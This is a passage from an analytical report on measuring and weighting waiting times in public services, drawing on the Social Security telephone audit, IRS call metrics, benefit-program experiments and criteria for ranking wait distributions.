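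Records of waits should include the wait estimates people were given, because those estimates affect who stays. *To Wait or Not to Wait* (2018), a statistical study of call centers, notes that callers can adapt their patience to the wait they expect. Dropouts may therefore rise after an agency changes its announcements, even if the queue has not become slower.

### Why completed cases give too low an average

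Suppose 100 people call an agency. It answers 40 of them at minute 10, and 30 hang up at minute 15. It answers 15 of the remaining 30 at minute 30 and the other 15 at minute 60. The mean wait for the 70 answered calls is 25 minutes, and the median is 10.

Counting each person who hung up as a 15-minute wait would lower the mean to 22 minutes. But 15 minutes is how long they were willing to wait, not how long the agency would have taken to answer. Queueing researchers call the first patience and the second the offered wait, or virtual waiting time. *Robust Queueing for Single-Server Queues with Abandonment* (2026) treats the offered wait as a basic measure of congestion and notes that the delay announcements callers hear are based on it.

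If an employee answers a call, the record gives the offered wait, which is the time a caller must wait to reach an employee. If the caller hangs up first, the record shows only that the offered wait was longer than the time they spent on the line. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored.

The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard method in medical research, counts each censored case for as long as it was observed. Each time somebody gets an answer, it calculates the share of people on the line who have to keep waiting, and it multiplies these shares together. In the example, 60 of 100 callers are still waiting after minute 10, a share of 0.6. The 30 who hang up at minute 15 then leave the calculation. At minute 30, half of those still on the line have to keep waiting, so the estimated share still waiting falls to 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. At minute 60 it falls to zero.

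By this estimate, 40 percent of callers faced a wait of 10 minutes, 30 percent faced 30 minutes and 30 percent faced an hour. The mean is 31 minutes instead of 25, and the median is 30 instead of 10. In effect, the method assumes that the people who left would have fared like the people who stayed.

That assumption can fail. *Self-reporting and screening* (2018), which develops related methods for patients who leave emergency departments, assumes that patience and waiting time are independent. This is false if the people facing the longest waits hear a discouraging estimate and hang up. If all 30 dropouts in the example had been in a slower queue and would have waited the full hour, the true mean would be 35.5 minutes. An auditor can reduce this error by making a separate estimate for each queue and priority class, including classes created by a prediction. If the longest waits all end in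 dropout, the auditor can't estimate the mean from the data but may still be able to estimate the median.

Emergency departments have a different gap in their records. Staff often discover that a patient has left only when they call the patient's name. They then know how long the patient would have waited, but not when the patient gave up. For measuring waits, the time the patient would have waited is more useful than the time they gave up, provided that the hospital records when the name was called.

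People who give up also shorten the wait for those behind them. *Graph-based Modeling and Simulation of Emergency Services Communication Systems* (2024) cites a heavily loaded call center where the average wait falls from 8.8 seconds to 3.7 when 3.1 percent of callers give up. Kaplan–Meier estimates still reflect this effect, because they describe how long a very patient person would wait in a queue that others are leaving. Waits would be longer if everyone stayed.

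### The Social Security telephone audit

The national telephone line of the Social Security Administration (SSA) received about 94 million calls in fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025). Senator Elizabeth Warren asked for an audit of its published wait times, and the SSA Office of the Inspector General released the resulting report, *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics*, in December 2025.

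The agency publishes an "average speed of answer". When the estimated wait is over five minutes, the system offers the caller a callback. The average counts callers who accept the first offer as having waited zero minutes, and it counts only the time on hold for those who accept a later offer. It excludes the time until the callback and the time in the automated menu, which averaged 2.6 minutes from May to September.

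The agency also tracked how long people waited if they stayed on the line and how long callbacks took. The table compares these averages, in minutes, with the published one. The last two rows are estimates.

| | October 2024 | January 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published average speed of answer | 12.7 | 29.7 | 7.0 |
| Average hold, callers who stayed on the line | 51 | 100 | 19 |
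| Average wait for a callback | 109 | 152 | 62 |
| Share of answered callers who held | 25% | 30% | 37% |
| Average time to reach an employee | 95 | 137 | 46 |

For September, the estimate works like this. If the published average of 7 minutes combines holds averaging 19 minutes with zeros for callbacks, then 7/19 of the callers who reached an employee had held, or about 37 percent. The average time to reach an employee was then

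(0.37 × 19) + (0.63 × 62) ≈ 46 minutes

This calculation assumes that everyone who got through either held the whole time or took the first callback offer, and that the two averages cover all of these people. It can be checked against the full-year counts. Employees answered 9.3 million calls from people who held and made 23.8 million callbacks, so 28 percent of these calls were with people who had held. Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* gives a published average of 15.9 minutes for the year and an average hold of 59 minutes, which imply 27 percent. With the actual counts and the year's average callback wait of 108.6 minutes, the average wait for people who reached an employee was about 95 minutes.

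Even these figures cover only people who got through. The agency's wait averages exclude about 25 million calls that ended without service during the year. Some of those callers got a busy message, but 21.3 million calls ended after joining the queue for an employee. Employees handled about 33 million calls, so roughly two in five queued calls never reached one. The share of people who never got through may be lower, since one person can make several calls. In September, callers who gave up in the queue had waited 22 minutes on average, longer than the average hold for those who got an answer.

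The agency's total for abandoned calls combines three outcomes that an analyst should separate. If a caller hangs up, the offered wait is censored at that moment. If a caller doesn't answer any of three callback attempts, the agency still knows when it first rang, so it could include that wait in its average. In the third case, employees had not made the callback by the end of the day, and the agency cancelled it instead of carrying it over to the next day. A request made at 3 p.m. could therefore never produce a recorded wait of 20 hours, and the 62-minute average is probably lower than it would have been if the agency had called back everyone who asked.

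The agency also had no data on the median wait. Callers who accepted a callback got no estimate of when it would come, and the agency didn't record the estimated wait they had heard before accepting. It published average hold and callback times in March 2025 but had removed them from its performance website by July. Nextgov reports that the commissioner, Frank Bisignano, told lawmakers that the agency changed its measures to avoid discouraging people from calling. A high average could put off someone who would be happy with a callback, but a seven-minute average gives that person little idea of when to expect one.

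### The agency's case

The auditors recalculated the published figures and found them accurate. They also concluded that service had improved. The Social Security Administration emphasized both findings in *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025). Employees and automated services together served 68 million callers, 65 percent more than the year before. Automation handled about 2.9 million calls a month, up from about 300,000.

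The less flattering measures also show that the agency's service improved. Average hold and callback times both fell sharply between October 2024 and September 2025, and the estimated time to reach an employee roughly halved. The published average fell by 45 percent over the same period, so its trend was about right even though its level was wrong. Callbacks are also useful because people can do other things while they wait.

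Calls handled by automation are harder to judge. The agency surveys callers after they speak to an employee, and 87 percent of those who answered said it had resolved their issue on first contact. Callers who deal only with the automated system don't get this survey, though they can leave feedback on the website. From May to September, 3.8 million callers left the automated menu without completing anything.

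The published trend won't always be reliable either. Suppose half of the answered callers who held in September had taken callbacks instead, and the average waits on hold and for a callback had stayed the same. The published figure would have fallen from 7 minutes to 3.5, while the average time to reach an employee would have risen from 46 minutes to 54.

### The 2026 figures and the continuing dispute

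More people seem to be getting through. A Social Security Administration performance table shows that employees served 22.9 million callers on the national line from October 2025 to April 2026, up from 17.5 million in the same months a year earlier. With self-service included, the agency served 36 million of 48.3 million calls, so about a quarter ended without service. The average speed of answer was 8.4 minutes.

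The published average then dropped further. Bisignano (2026) told Congress in *Statement for the Record* that it was under five minutes in May and that self-service or callbacks now resolved nearly 74 percent of calls. In an August press release, the Social Security Administration (2026) reported an average of 0.6 minutes for July and no busy messages for four months. It described this as a 98 percent reduction from 34 minutes in fiscal year 2024. In the agency's table, however, 34 minutes is the average for October to April of that year. *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* gives 28 minutes as the average for the full year.

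An average of 0.6 minutes could mean that employees now answer almost everyone at once, in which case few callers would be offered a callback. The average would also be 0.6 minutes if 3 percent of answered callers held for 20 minutes and the other 97 percent waited for callbacks. The average callback wait would show which is closer to the truth, but neither the table nor the press release includes it.

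PLANSPONSOR's *Bisignano, Lawmakers Get Testy in Clash Over Social Security* reports that Representative Judy Chu pressed Bisignano at a June 2026 House hearing to acknowledge that callers who choose a callback are counted as waiting zero minutes. In The Daily Upside's *Has Customer Service Actually Improved at the Social Security Administration?*, Kathleen Romig of the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank, said it was hard to believe that service had improved so dramatically after staff cuts, though she hoped she was wrong.

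ABC News' *After long waits at the Social Security Administration, its chief says things* (2026) reports another criticism, that the agency has moved its bottlenecks instead of removing them. Since July 2025, the agency has assigned about 1,000 field office employees a day to the national phone line, and they do no field office work on those days. The auditors did not examine the effect on the offices.

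The agency's table offers some support for both sides. Field office employees served 11.8 million callers from October to April, down from 15.3 million a year earlier, though self-service more than made up the difference. Over the same period, the average wait for office visitors fell from 23.4 minutes to 20.8, and the time to process an initial disability claim fell from 232 days to 195. These declines don't suggest that the wait simply moved from the telephone to the office or to new disability claims. The table doesn't show whether callers who used the field offices' self-service got the help they wanted.

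### "Level of service" at the tax agency

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has had a similar argument over its "level of service", which it describes as a measure of whether callers can reach an employee when they ask for one. For the 2024 filing season, from January to April, it reported a level of 88 percent and an average wait of three minutes. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *Telephone Level of Service and Average Wait Times Do Not Fully Reflect* (2025) shows that both figures cover only 33 telephone lines, which handled about two-thirds of answered calls. Across all 60 staffed lines, the level was 63 percent and the average wait was eight minutes. The level for the 33 main lines was also lower over the full fiscal year, at 65 percent.

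The IRS starts timing a caller's wait again whenever a transfer puts them in a new queue, and it does not report the total time each person spends waiting. In fiscal year 2024, employees transferred about a third of calls without resolving them. The published average wait could therefore fall while more people waited in two or three queues.

The inspectors recommended publishing waits for all lines that offer live help, throughout the year. The IRS refused, arguing that most callers use its main helpline, that figures for more than a hundred lines would confuse the public, and that keeping them up to date would be a burden. The inspectors replied that the agency already monitors the overall average. The worry about confusion is reasonable, but the IRS could address it by publishing a short table of the busiest lines instead of a single average for the main ones.

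The Taxpayer Advocate Service, the IRS's internal watchdog for taxpayers, published such a table in *National Taxpayer Advocate issues mid-year report to Congress* (2026). In the 2026 filing season, the main lines had a 73 percent level of service and an average wait of eight minutes. On the line for people who cannot pay their tax bill in full, employees answered 31 percent of calls and the average wait was 45 minutes. Employees answered 19 percent of calls on the line for people whose returns the IRS had held back over suspected identity theft.

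Across the agency, employees answered 21 percent of 48.1 million calls. That figure may overstate failure, because a recorded message may have given some of the other callers what they needed. The level of service can understate it, because it leaves out callers who hang up before joining a queue. According to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *The IRS Does Not Accurately Measure the Quality of Telephone Service*, the IRS counts people who hang up before joining a queue separately from those who hang up after. An auditor could bound the true answer rate by calculating it twice, first assuming that everyone who hung up before joining a queue wanted an employee, and then that nobody did.

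A narrow measure can also shift waiting to places where nobody measures it. The IRS employees who answer the main telephone lines also process letters and paper cases. To meet high level-of-service targets, the IRS kept so many of them on the telephones that they spent nearly 1.3 million hours of the 2023 filing season waiting for calls, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2026). Meanwhile, paper piled up. The IRS lowered the telephone target for 2026. In January it replaced the level of service with a rate that also counts live chats, and it planned to introduce a combined rate that includes paper cases by October. The Taxpayer Advocate Service welcomed the combined rate but wants it to show whether the IRS resolved the taxpayer's problem.

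### Waits that begin before anyone asks

Measuring a wait from the first request still misses any time before it. If a tree falls across a pavement and nobody reports it for a month, the city's records leave out that month. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, found a way to estimate this reporting delay from a city's own records.

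The difficulty is that a neighborhood with few reports may have few fallen trees or few people who report them. Reports of separate incidents can't distinguish the two, but duplicate reports of the same incident can. The first report proves that the problem exists. The speed at which further reports arrive then shows how readily people in that area report such a problem. If reports arrive at random at a constant rate, that rate is

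number of duplicate reports ÷ total time observed after the first report

and the average delay before the first report is one divided by the rate. The count for each incident stops when the city inspects it or starts work, or after a fixed period, because people have less reason to report it after that.

For example, suppose two neighborhoods each have 300 incident-days of observation, with 30 duplicate reports in one and 10 in the other. The reporting rates are 0.1 and 0.033 a day, so problems go unreported for 10 days on average in the first neighborhood and 30 in the second. If the city responds five days after every first report, its records show equal service, but residents live with a problem for an average of 15 days in the first neighborhood and 35 in the second.

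Liu and colleagues applied the method to over 100,000 reports to New York City's parks department and over 900,000 to two Chicago departments. Some neighborhoods reported problems three times as fast as others, even after allowing for the type of incident. In New York, the rate in downtown Manhattan was three times that in Queens. Reporting was faster in areas with higher incomes, more college graduates, a larger white population and greater density. A city that responds in the order of first reports therefore gives these areas an advantage, because their problems enter the queue sooner.

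The method depends on duplicate reports arriving at the same rate as first reports. It would overestimate the delay if people stayed silent because they assumed somebody else had already called. Liu and colleagues checked their estimates against storms, when the time of the damage is roughly known. New York's parks department is using the results in its operations.

Duplicate requests can't help measure waits for benefit claims or medical referrals, because nobody else files a request for the same need. An organisation could instead ask a sample of applicants when their need began and how often they had already tried to get help, then compare the answers across groups. The sample would still miss people who never apply, so the organisation would also have to look for them outside its own records.

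## Estimating what delay and uncertainty cost people

A good record of waits shows how long people waited, but not how much the waiting harmed them. During an hour on hold, one caller may miss a coffee break and another may lose an hour's pay. A scheduler can account for that difference only if someone estimates how much delay harms different people. Much of the best evidence comes from American benefit programs, where chance or a staggered rollout exposed similar people to different procedures.

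### Three kinds of burden

Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan, who study public administration, use the term administrative burden for people's experience of a policy as onerous. Their *Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net* (2025) divides this burden into three kinds of costs. Learning costs come from finding out that a service exists and what it requires. Compliance costs are the time and effort spent on paperwork, documents and other demands. Psychological costs are people's emotional responses to dealing with the state, such as stress or shame.

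One wait can involve all three. A person who spends an hour on hold bears a compliance cost. If the call ends before anyone explains which documents to send, the person also has to find that out another way, and may worry about whether the rent money will come. Herd and Moynihan argue that people with the fewest resources and the greatest needs may struggle most with such burdens, so the same wait may harm them more.

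The three categories work well as a checklist, but they don't measure any cost. They also help identify a way of raising throughput that wouldn't show up in a log of completed cases. An office that stops helping people fill in forms can process more forms per employee, because applicants do part of the work.

### Why an uncertain wait can cost more than a known one

If an agency promises to call back in exactly two hours, the person can go to work or fetch a child from school, and has to be free only when the phone rings. If the call is instead equally likely to come at any time in the next four hours, the average wait is still two hours, but the person has to stay reachable until it comes. Someone who can stay free for only three hours has a one in four chance of missing it. In 2025, the Social Security Administration gave callers who accepted a callback no estimate of when it would come.

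Uncertainty also makes it harder to plan spending. A family with savings for 60 days can just manage if a benefit is certain to arrive on day 60. If the benefit has an equal chance of arriving on day 30 or day 90, the mean wait is the same, but the later date would leave the family without money for 30 days. Whenever each extra day of waiting does more harm than the day before, an uncertain wait does more harm on average than a fixed wait with the same mean.

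An uncertain wait can also be better than a predictable one. If a job offer lapses unless a work permit arrives within ten days, a permit that always takes 15 days comes too late, while one that is equally likely to take 5 or 25 days saves the job half the time. Whether uncertainty makes a wait more harmful depends on how that harm builds up over time. In most benefit programs people run down their savings as they wait, so the family's situation is probably more typical than the job applicant's.

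### Indiana's task queue

In December 2006, Indiana gave IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to help process welfare applications and renewals. The contract covered food benefits (the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, or SNAP), cash aid for poor families with children (Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, or TANF) and Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. The state wanted less fraud, lower administrative costs and more convenient access. In *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, Wu and Meyer (2023) used the records of nearly 3 million recipients to study what happened.

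Under the old system, each caseworker had a list of families and guided them through the whole process, usually face to face. Under the new one, software put tasks into a queue for call center workers, and applicants spoke to a different person every time they called. About 1,500 of the state agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM's call centers, but the state still made the final decision on eligibility.

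Calls soon overwhelmed the centers, and tens of thousands went unanswered. Workers often treated a mistake on a form as a refusal to cooperate, and the notices didn't explain the mistake. A single missing document could lead to a denial, even when the applicant had sent it and nobody had processed it. About 11,000 documents were waiting in December 2007, and by early 2009 the number of lost documents had reached nearly 283,000.

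Wu and Meyer also cite a 2018 book by Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist, which reports that workers fell so far behind that they sometimes recommended premature denials to make their performance look timely. The applicants then had to reapply or appeal, and either could take months. A log of decision times would count such a denial as a quick completion and time the second application separately. This evidence comes from Eubanks's reporting and not from the enrollment records, so it shows that the practice existed but not how often it happened.

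The rollout reached 12 mostly rural counties in October 2007, 27 more in March 2008 and another 20 in May 2008. The state halted it in January 2009, when 59 of 92 counties and 48 percent of the caseload were on the new system. It ended the contract that December. Because the rollout stopped partway, Wu and Meyer could compare the 59 counties with those that never changed, leaving out the two most populous. Food benefit enrollment in the two groups had moved in parallel for 18 years before the rollout.

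| | Food benefits | Cash aid | Medicaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in enrollment after one year | −15% | −24% | −4% |
| Change in the share of recipients leaving each month | +0.74 points | +1.05 points | +0.04 points (not significant) |
| Usual time between renewals | 6 to 12 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Enrollment gap four years after the system ended | −3% (not significant) | none | −2% |

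The monthly entry rate fell by about the same amount in all three programs, which differed mainly in how many people left. The renewal process is a likelier explanation for this than differences between the families enrolled. People who must renew every six months go through the queue twice as often as those who renew every year, and may drop out each time. Families on cash aid may be poorer and cope less well with bureaucracy, but Wu and Meyer found nearly the same pattern among people who had been enrolled in all three programs at once. Over three years, those people's enrollment fell by 11.5 percent in cash aid and 4.2 percent in food benefits, and barely changed in Medicaid.

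In counties with high poverty rates, enrollment fell by a further 8 percentage points in food benefits and 14 percentage points in cash aid.

The main threat to these estimates is the recession that began during the rollout. Wu and Meyer found that unemployment followed similar paths in both groups of counties, and that enrollment in Social Security and Medicare, which IBM did not handle, showed no significant change. Comparisons with border counties in neighboring states gave similar results for food benefits. The Medicaid estimate is the weakest of the three because it loses statistical significance when the calculation accounts for whole regions switching at the same time.

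A bigger problem for estimating the effect of waiting is that the new system changed many things at once. Families lost a familiar caseworker, waited longer on the phone, had to resend documents and faced stricter treatment of errors. The 15 percent fall is the combined effect of all the changes, and nobody can say how much of it came from the wait.

### Interviews in Los Angeles

Two California studies tested much smaller changes. Everyone who applies for food benefits must complete an interview with a caseworker, usually by phone. Los Angeles County set the time without asking the applicant and announced it by mail. A caseworker called up to three times within the scheduled window. Applicants who missed the calls had to reschedule, and the county denied any application that went 30 days without an interview.

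In late 2018 and early 2019, the county denied a third of the applications that came through one widely used website because of a missed interview, and only 6.5 percent because the household was ineligible. Some applicants told surveyors that the appointment clashed with work or family duties, and some said they never knew about it.

Giannella, Homonoff and colleagues (2024), in *Administrative Burden and Procedural Denials*, tested an alternative with 65,000 applicants. All of them got an appointment in the usual way, but a randomly chosen group also got the number of a call center where they could do the interview whenever they liked. Getting the number raised approvals by 6 percentage points. In their 2023 draft, 28 percent of the group with the number were approved within five days, compared with 14 percent of the others. Some of the others caught up later by reapplying, and after five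 months the gap in the share who had ever received benefits was 2.2 points.

Only about half of the people who got the number called it. If the offer helped only those callers, it raised approval among them by around 12 points.

An on-demand line could have helped its users at the expense of other applicants, since the same pool of caseworkers served both. Giannella and colleagues tracked applicants without the number as the line spread from office to office, and found that their approval rate did not fall. The line's benefit also persisted during a surge of applications at the end of 2020. However, the county was hiring caseworkers at the time, so an office with a fixed staff might do less well.

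Of these studies, the experiment comes closest to testing uncertainty, because it let applicants choose when to have their call instead of being assigned a time they might not know about. But it also made the whole process faster, so the 6 points combine the value of control with the value of speed. The same problem arises in *The Effects of Administrative Burden on Program Equity and Performance* (Pierce and Moulton 2023), which studies a reform of an American foreclosure prevention program. It associates a 23 percent increase in the rate of benefit receipt with changes that both simplified the application and shortened the wait.

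### Interview dates in San Francisco

People who receive food benefits have to renew them, which in San Francisco requires an interview. The county spread the interviews over the month to even out its caseworkers' workload, assigning dates in a way that was effectively random. Every household's deadline was the last day of the month, so one with an interview on the 2nd had four weeks to reschedule a missed call or find a missing payslip, while one with an interview on the 27th had a few days.

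Homonoff and Somerville (2021) found in *Program Recertification Costs* that households given the latest dates were 22 percent less likely to renew successfully than those given the earliest. The American Economic Association's *Stopping the churn* (2021) puts the drop at 10 percentage points. Some eligible households must have failed to renew, because the date would have made no difference if only ineligible ones had.

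According to Homonoff and Somerville's 2020 manuscript, households with late interview dates were no more likely to miss the first appointment. But they were 7 percentage points less likely to complete any interview, because those who missed the first had less time to arrange another. The harm therefore came from combining a later place in the queue with a fixed deadline. Spreading out the interviews used staff sensibly, and measuring interviews per caseworker would not have revealed the problem.

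Most households that failed to renew because of a late date were soon back on the program, but a quarter stayed off for over a year. The average loss was $558 in benefits over the following year, but that quarter lost more than $2,000 each. Their losses account for about $500 of the $558 average, or about nine-tenths of the total. The other three-quarters lost less than $80 each on average. An agency that knew only the average would badly underestimate the loss to the households hurt most.

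### What happened to people's debts

Lost benefits are only part of the cost if people borrow to replace them. *The Financial Consequences of Being Denied Benefit Access* (Homonoff, Lee and Meckel, 2025) linked the households in both California studies to their credit records.

In Los Angeles, applicants who got benefits only because of the flexible interview owed an estimated $236 less on credit cards in the first year than they otherwise would have. The difference grew to $1,394 in the second year and $2,436 in the third, about half of what comparable applicants owed. The share with a late payment fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. In San Francisco, households that lost benefits because of a late interview date owed about $500 more on credit cards in the following year, and their credit scores were 15 points lower. There was no effect on bankruptcies in either place.

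Indiana's new system seems to have done similar damage. Bhardwaj and Tabak's *Effect of Redetermination of Safety-net on Financial Distress and Local Crime* used the same staggered rollout and found more debts in collection, lower credit scores and, unlike in California, more bankruptcy filings.

The Los Angeles dollar figures may overstate the value of each extra approval. Homonoff and colleagues compared everyone who got the phone number with everyone who did not, then divided the difference by the increase in approvals. Approvals rose by about 6 percentage points, so $2,436 per extra approval corresponds to a difference of only about $150 per applicant. The division is valid if the phone number affected people's debts only by getting more of them approved. But it also sped up approval for many people who would have been approved anyway. If faster approval kept some of them out of debt,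 the method wrongly credits that gain to the extra approvals. The direction of the result would not change, but part of the cost would come from delay itself.

### Slow decisions on disability claims

*Does Delay Cause Decay?* (David Autor, Nicole Maestas and colleagues, 2015) isolates the effect of the length of a wait on applicants for Social Security Disability Insurance, the American program for workers who can no longer do substantial work. Applications go to examiners more or less at random, and some examiners take longer than others, so similar applicants can wait for different lengths of time for reasons unrelated to their health or work history.

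An extra 2.1 months of processing reduced applicants' annual earnings in later years by about $180, or 5 percent. Applicants have a strong reason not to work while they wait, because earning too much would undermine their claim. The longer they stay out of work, the harder it is to return. The study separates the effect of waiting from the effect of receiving benefits, which also discourages work.

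These losses look small in dollars because most applicants earn little after applying, but they last for years and come from the wait alone. They would not appear in any of the agency's own performance records. The estimates also exclude any harm applicants suffered while waiting, such as debt, eviction or untreated illness.

### Whether poorer people wait longer

If people with low incomes wait longer in general, a delay in one service adds to the delays they face elsewhere. Holt and Vinopal (2023), in *Examining inequality in the time cost of waiting*, compared waiting times by income using the American Time Use Survey, in which a national sample of people keep a diary of one day. People with low incomes spent about one minute more waiting for services on a typical day than people with high incomes, or at least six hours more a year. When they did wait, people with low incomes waited 12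 minutes longer. Family obligations, education, working hours and travel time did not explain the gap. Holt and Vinopal also reported that Black people with high incomes waited as long as people with low incomes of any race.

Hall and Thiele (2025), in *A comment on "Examining Inequality in the Time Cost of Waiting"*, reran the analysis. They reproduced the main results but found two minor coding errors and five places where the code differed from the article's description. They corrected these and tried other reasonable choices, such as a different method for the standard errors, weekly earnings instead of household income, and a definition of waiting that covered every service in the survey. They concluded that the basic income gap is robust, but that it remains after adjusting for other differences between people in only some versions of the analysis. They also concluded that the claim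 that the effect of income differs by race and ethnicity is not robust.

Holt and Vinopal answered these criticisms in *Response to Replication* (2025). They accept that their code mishandled missing incomes and wrongly included some people as a result. They say that correcting this error and adding the omitted weights and controls barely changes their estimates. They call the criticism of the race results misleading because, in their view, it targets the abstract's compressed wording rather than the results. They attribute the remaining sensitivity to the broader definition of waiting, which includes more leisure and entertainment.

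On that last point, Holt and Vinopal have the better argument, at least for public services, because queuing for a concert differs from queuing for a pharmacist. The race result is too uncertain to build into a scheduler. The basic gap by income remains, and it matters most here because people have lost the time whatever the statistical explanation.

Six hours a year is modest, though. At $15 an hour it is worth $90, while a San Francisco household that failed to renew because of a late interview lost $558 on average. A time diary records only the hours people spend waiting and doing nothing else, so it leaves out the 60 days between an application and a decision, while people go about their lives with less money.

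### The argument that waiting screens out people with less need

Some economists have defended burdens of this kind. Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser argued in 1982 that burdens can screen applicants when an agency can't observe need perfectly. If claiming a benefit takes time, people who need it badly will put up with the trouble, while people who need it less, or whose time is worth more, will not bother. This leaves more of the budget for those who remain, without closer inspection of anyone's circumstances.

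Critics reply that people with greater need are often less able to get through a difficult process. Illness, disability, little schooling or an unreliable phone can increase a person's need and make them more likely to miss a deadline.

Wu and Meyer's results support both sides, at different stages. After Indiana's change, people who newly joined the food program had incomes 8.9 percent lower, and were 6.7 percent more likely to have a disability in the household, than new entrants would have without the change. The new system had therefore deterred somewhat better-off applicants, as Nichols and Zeckhauser would predict. But the people who left the program also had 7.9 percent lower incomes and 5.1 percent higher rates of disability, so at renewal the system was removing needier people. The results for cash aid and Medicaid mostly point the same way but are less precise.

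Wu and Meyer suggest that burdens drive away the least needy at application and the most needy at renewal. Many people with a slight or passing need apply once, and a difficult form discourages some of them. People still enrolled at renewal tend to have lasting problems, and those who fail to renew are often the least able to cope.

The average income of people remaining in the food program fell 2.8 percent, which on its own looks like better targeting, even though the system was pushing out some of the poorest recipients. The split may also explain why earlier studies disagreed. Wu and Meyer cite one that found application costs improved targeting among first-time applicants for food benefits, while Homonoff and Somerville, who studied renewals, found that the households lost to late interviews were as needy as the average participant.

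The Los Angeles evidence gives less support to the screening argument, even for first applications. Giannella and colleagues found no sign that easier interviews brought in less needy people, and the gains were, if anything, largest among applicants who qualified for emergency benefits. Credit records also count against the argument. Homonoff and colleagues found that losing the benefit had substantial effects on debt, whereas it should hardly affect people's finances if those who drop out value the benefit little.

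Indiana's system had one success by its own standards, which was that overpayments of food benefits fell sharply compared with the rest of the country. Some of the people it kept out were therefore probably ineligible. Whether that justifies the system depends on how one weighs wrongful payments against wrongful denials. Wu and Meyer judge that the wrongful denials mostly affected needier people, which makes the trade-off hard to defend.

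Even a wait that screens perfectly is costly, because it also takes time from the people who stay in the queue. Suppose a claim takes three hours of waiting, and that time is worth $90 to each of ten applicants with well-paid work and $30 to each of the ninety others. If the ten give up because the benefit is worth less than $90 to them, the agency saves less than $900. The ninety who stay lose $2,700 worth of time, which benefits no one. Screening by delay can be worthwhile only if it deters many people for each one who waits, or if the money saved does far more good elsewhere.

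### From evidence to delay weights

A delay weight, the c in the cμ rule, is the harm of making one type of case wait an hour or a day longer. In principle, an agency can estimate it from three quantities: the time and money people spend while waiting, the extra probability of dropout for each day of delay, and the loss that follows a dropout.

The San Francisco study supplies two of the three. Moving a household's interview from the start of the month to the end reduced its chance of renewal by 10 percentage points, and failing to renew for that reason cost $558 on average. The expected loss is about $56 over a delay of roughly 27 days, or $2 a day. *SNAP Eligibility Enforcement and Program Adoption* (Homonoff 2024) includes a chart in which the renewal rate declines fairly steadily through the month, from about 51 percent to about 43, so a constant daily figure is a reasonable approximation.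 Adding the extra $500 of credit card debt would count some of the loss twice, because households probably borrowed part of it to replace the missing benefits.

This weight depends on the deadline as much as on the households. Homonoff told the American Economic Association that the agency could give everyone 30 days from the interview date to finish their paperwork. If it did, a later interview would probably do much less harm, and the $2 a day would shrink. Before an agency reorders a queue to protect people from a harmful delay, it should check whether its own rules cause the harm.

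The disability study gives a different kind of weight, measured in lost earnings. If 2.1 months of delay reduce later earnings by $180 a year, each month of delay reduces them by about $85 a year for as long as the effect lasts. An agency could compare this loss with the cost of hiring more examiners. The average is less useful for deciding which applicant goes first, because it does not show who loses most from waiting.

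Valuing waiting time at each person's wage would be a mistake in most public services. An hour of a low-paid cleaner's time would count for less than an hour of a lawyer's, so a scheduler that minimized total cost would put the cleaner behind the lawyer. Using the same hourly value for everyone avoids this, and the agency can still count consequences such as lost benefits separately.

The evidence is too thin to put a number on several costs, most clearly the psychological ones. Equitable Growth's *Measuring psychological burdens in access to U.S. social programs* (2024), which covers stress and stigma among applicants for food benefits, calls for better measures of these burdens and of the time an application takes from start to finish. None of the studies described here separates the cost of uncertainty about a wait from the cost of its length. An experiment could separate them by giving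 a random half of applicants an accurate estimate of their wait without changing the order of service. The existing figures come from American programs for people with low incomes, and there is no good reason to apply $2 a day to a medical referral or a planning permit.

An agency may not need a precise weight, however. In the earlier example of half-hour and two-hour claims, long claims go first only if their weight is more than four times that of short ones. If every plausible estimate of that ratio is between one and three, better data would not change the order. If the estimates run from two to eight, the choice of weight decides who waits, and the agency would be guessing. It should then publish the range, show who would wait at each end, and have someone with the authority to choose the weight do so openly.

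## Choosing a criterion for the whole distribution of waits

An agency with good delay weights still has to decide whether to shorten many waits a little or a few waits a lot. To decide consistently, it needs a criterion, which is a rule for ranking whole distributions of waits.

### Three policies for the same hundred people

Suppose an office serves 100 people and can choose among three policies. Under P, everyone waits 10 minutes. Under Q, 90 people wait 4 minutes and 10 people wait 50 minutes. Under R, 80 people wait 6 minutes and 20 people wait 20 minutes.

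| Minutes | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 8.6 | 8.8 |
| 90th percentile | 10 | 4 | 20 |
| Average of the longest tenth | 10 | 50 | 20 |
| Longest wait | 10 | 50 | 20 |
| Generalized Gini, evenly falling weights | 10 | 12.7 | 11.0 |

An office that minimizes the mean wait or the 90th percentile will choose Q. One that minimizes the average of the longest tenth of waits, the longest wait, or the generalized Gini function (explained below) will choose P. R is not the best on any of these measures, but it has the lowest mean of any policy that keeps every wait to 24 minutes or less.

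Small changes in a criterion can change the choice. P has the lowest 95th percentile, but Q has the lowest 90th. If the limit is 15 minutes instead of 24, only P qualifies. If it is an hour, all three qualify and Q is chosen because it has the lowest mean. The increase in the average wait needed to shorten the longest wait also varies. Moving from Q to R adds 12 seconds to the average and cuts the longest wait from 50 minutes to 20. Moving from R to P adds another 72 seconds to the average but cuts the longest wait by only 10 more minutes.

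### What each criterion leaves out

Let W_i be the wait of person i among n people, and let W_(1) be the longest wait, W_(2) the second longest, and so on.

| Criterion | Formula | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Need-weighted mean | (c_1W_1 + … + c_nW_n) ÷ (c_1 + … + c_n), where c_i is person i's delay weight | How unequal the waits are among people with the same weight |
| Percentile target | At least a share p of people must have W_i ≤ d | How far beyond d the others wait |
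| Worst-share average | (W_(1) + … + W_(k)) ÷ k, where k is the chosen share of n | Every wait outside that share |
| Maximum wait | W_(1) | Everyone except the person who waits longest |
| Gap between groups | Highest group mean − lowest group mean | How long everyone waits, and differences within groups |
| Worst-off group | Highest group mean | Differences within that group, and the waits of other groups |
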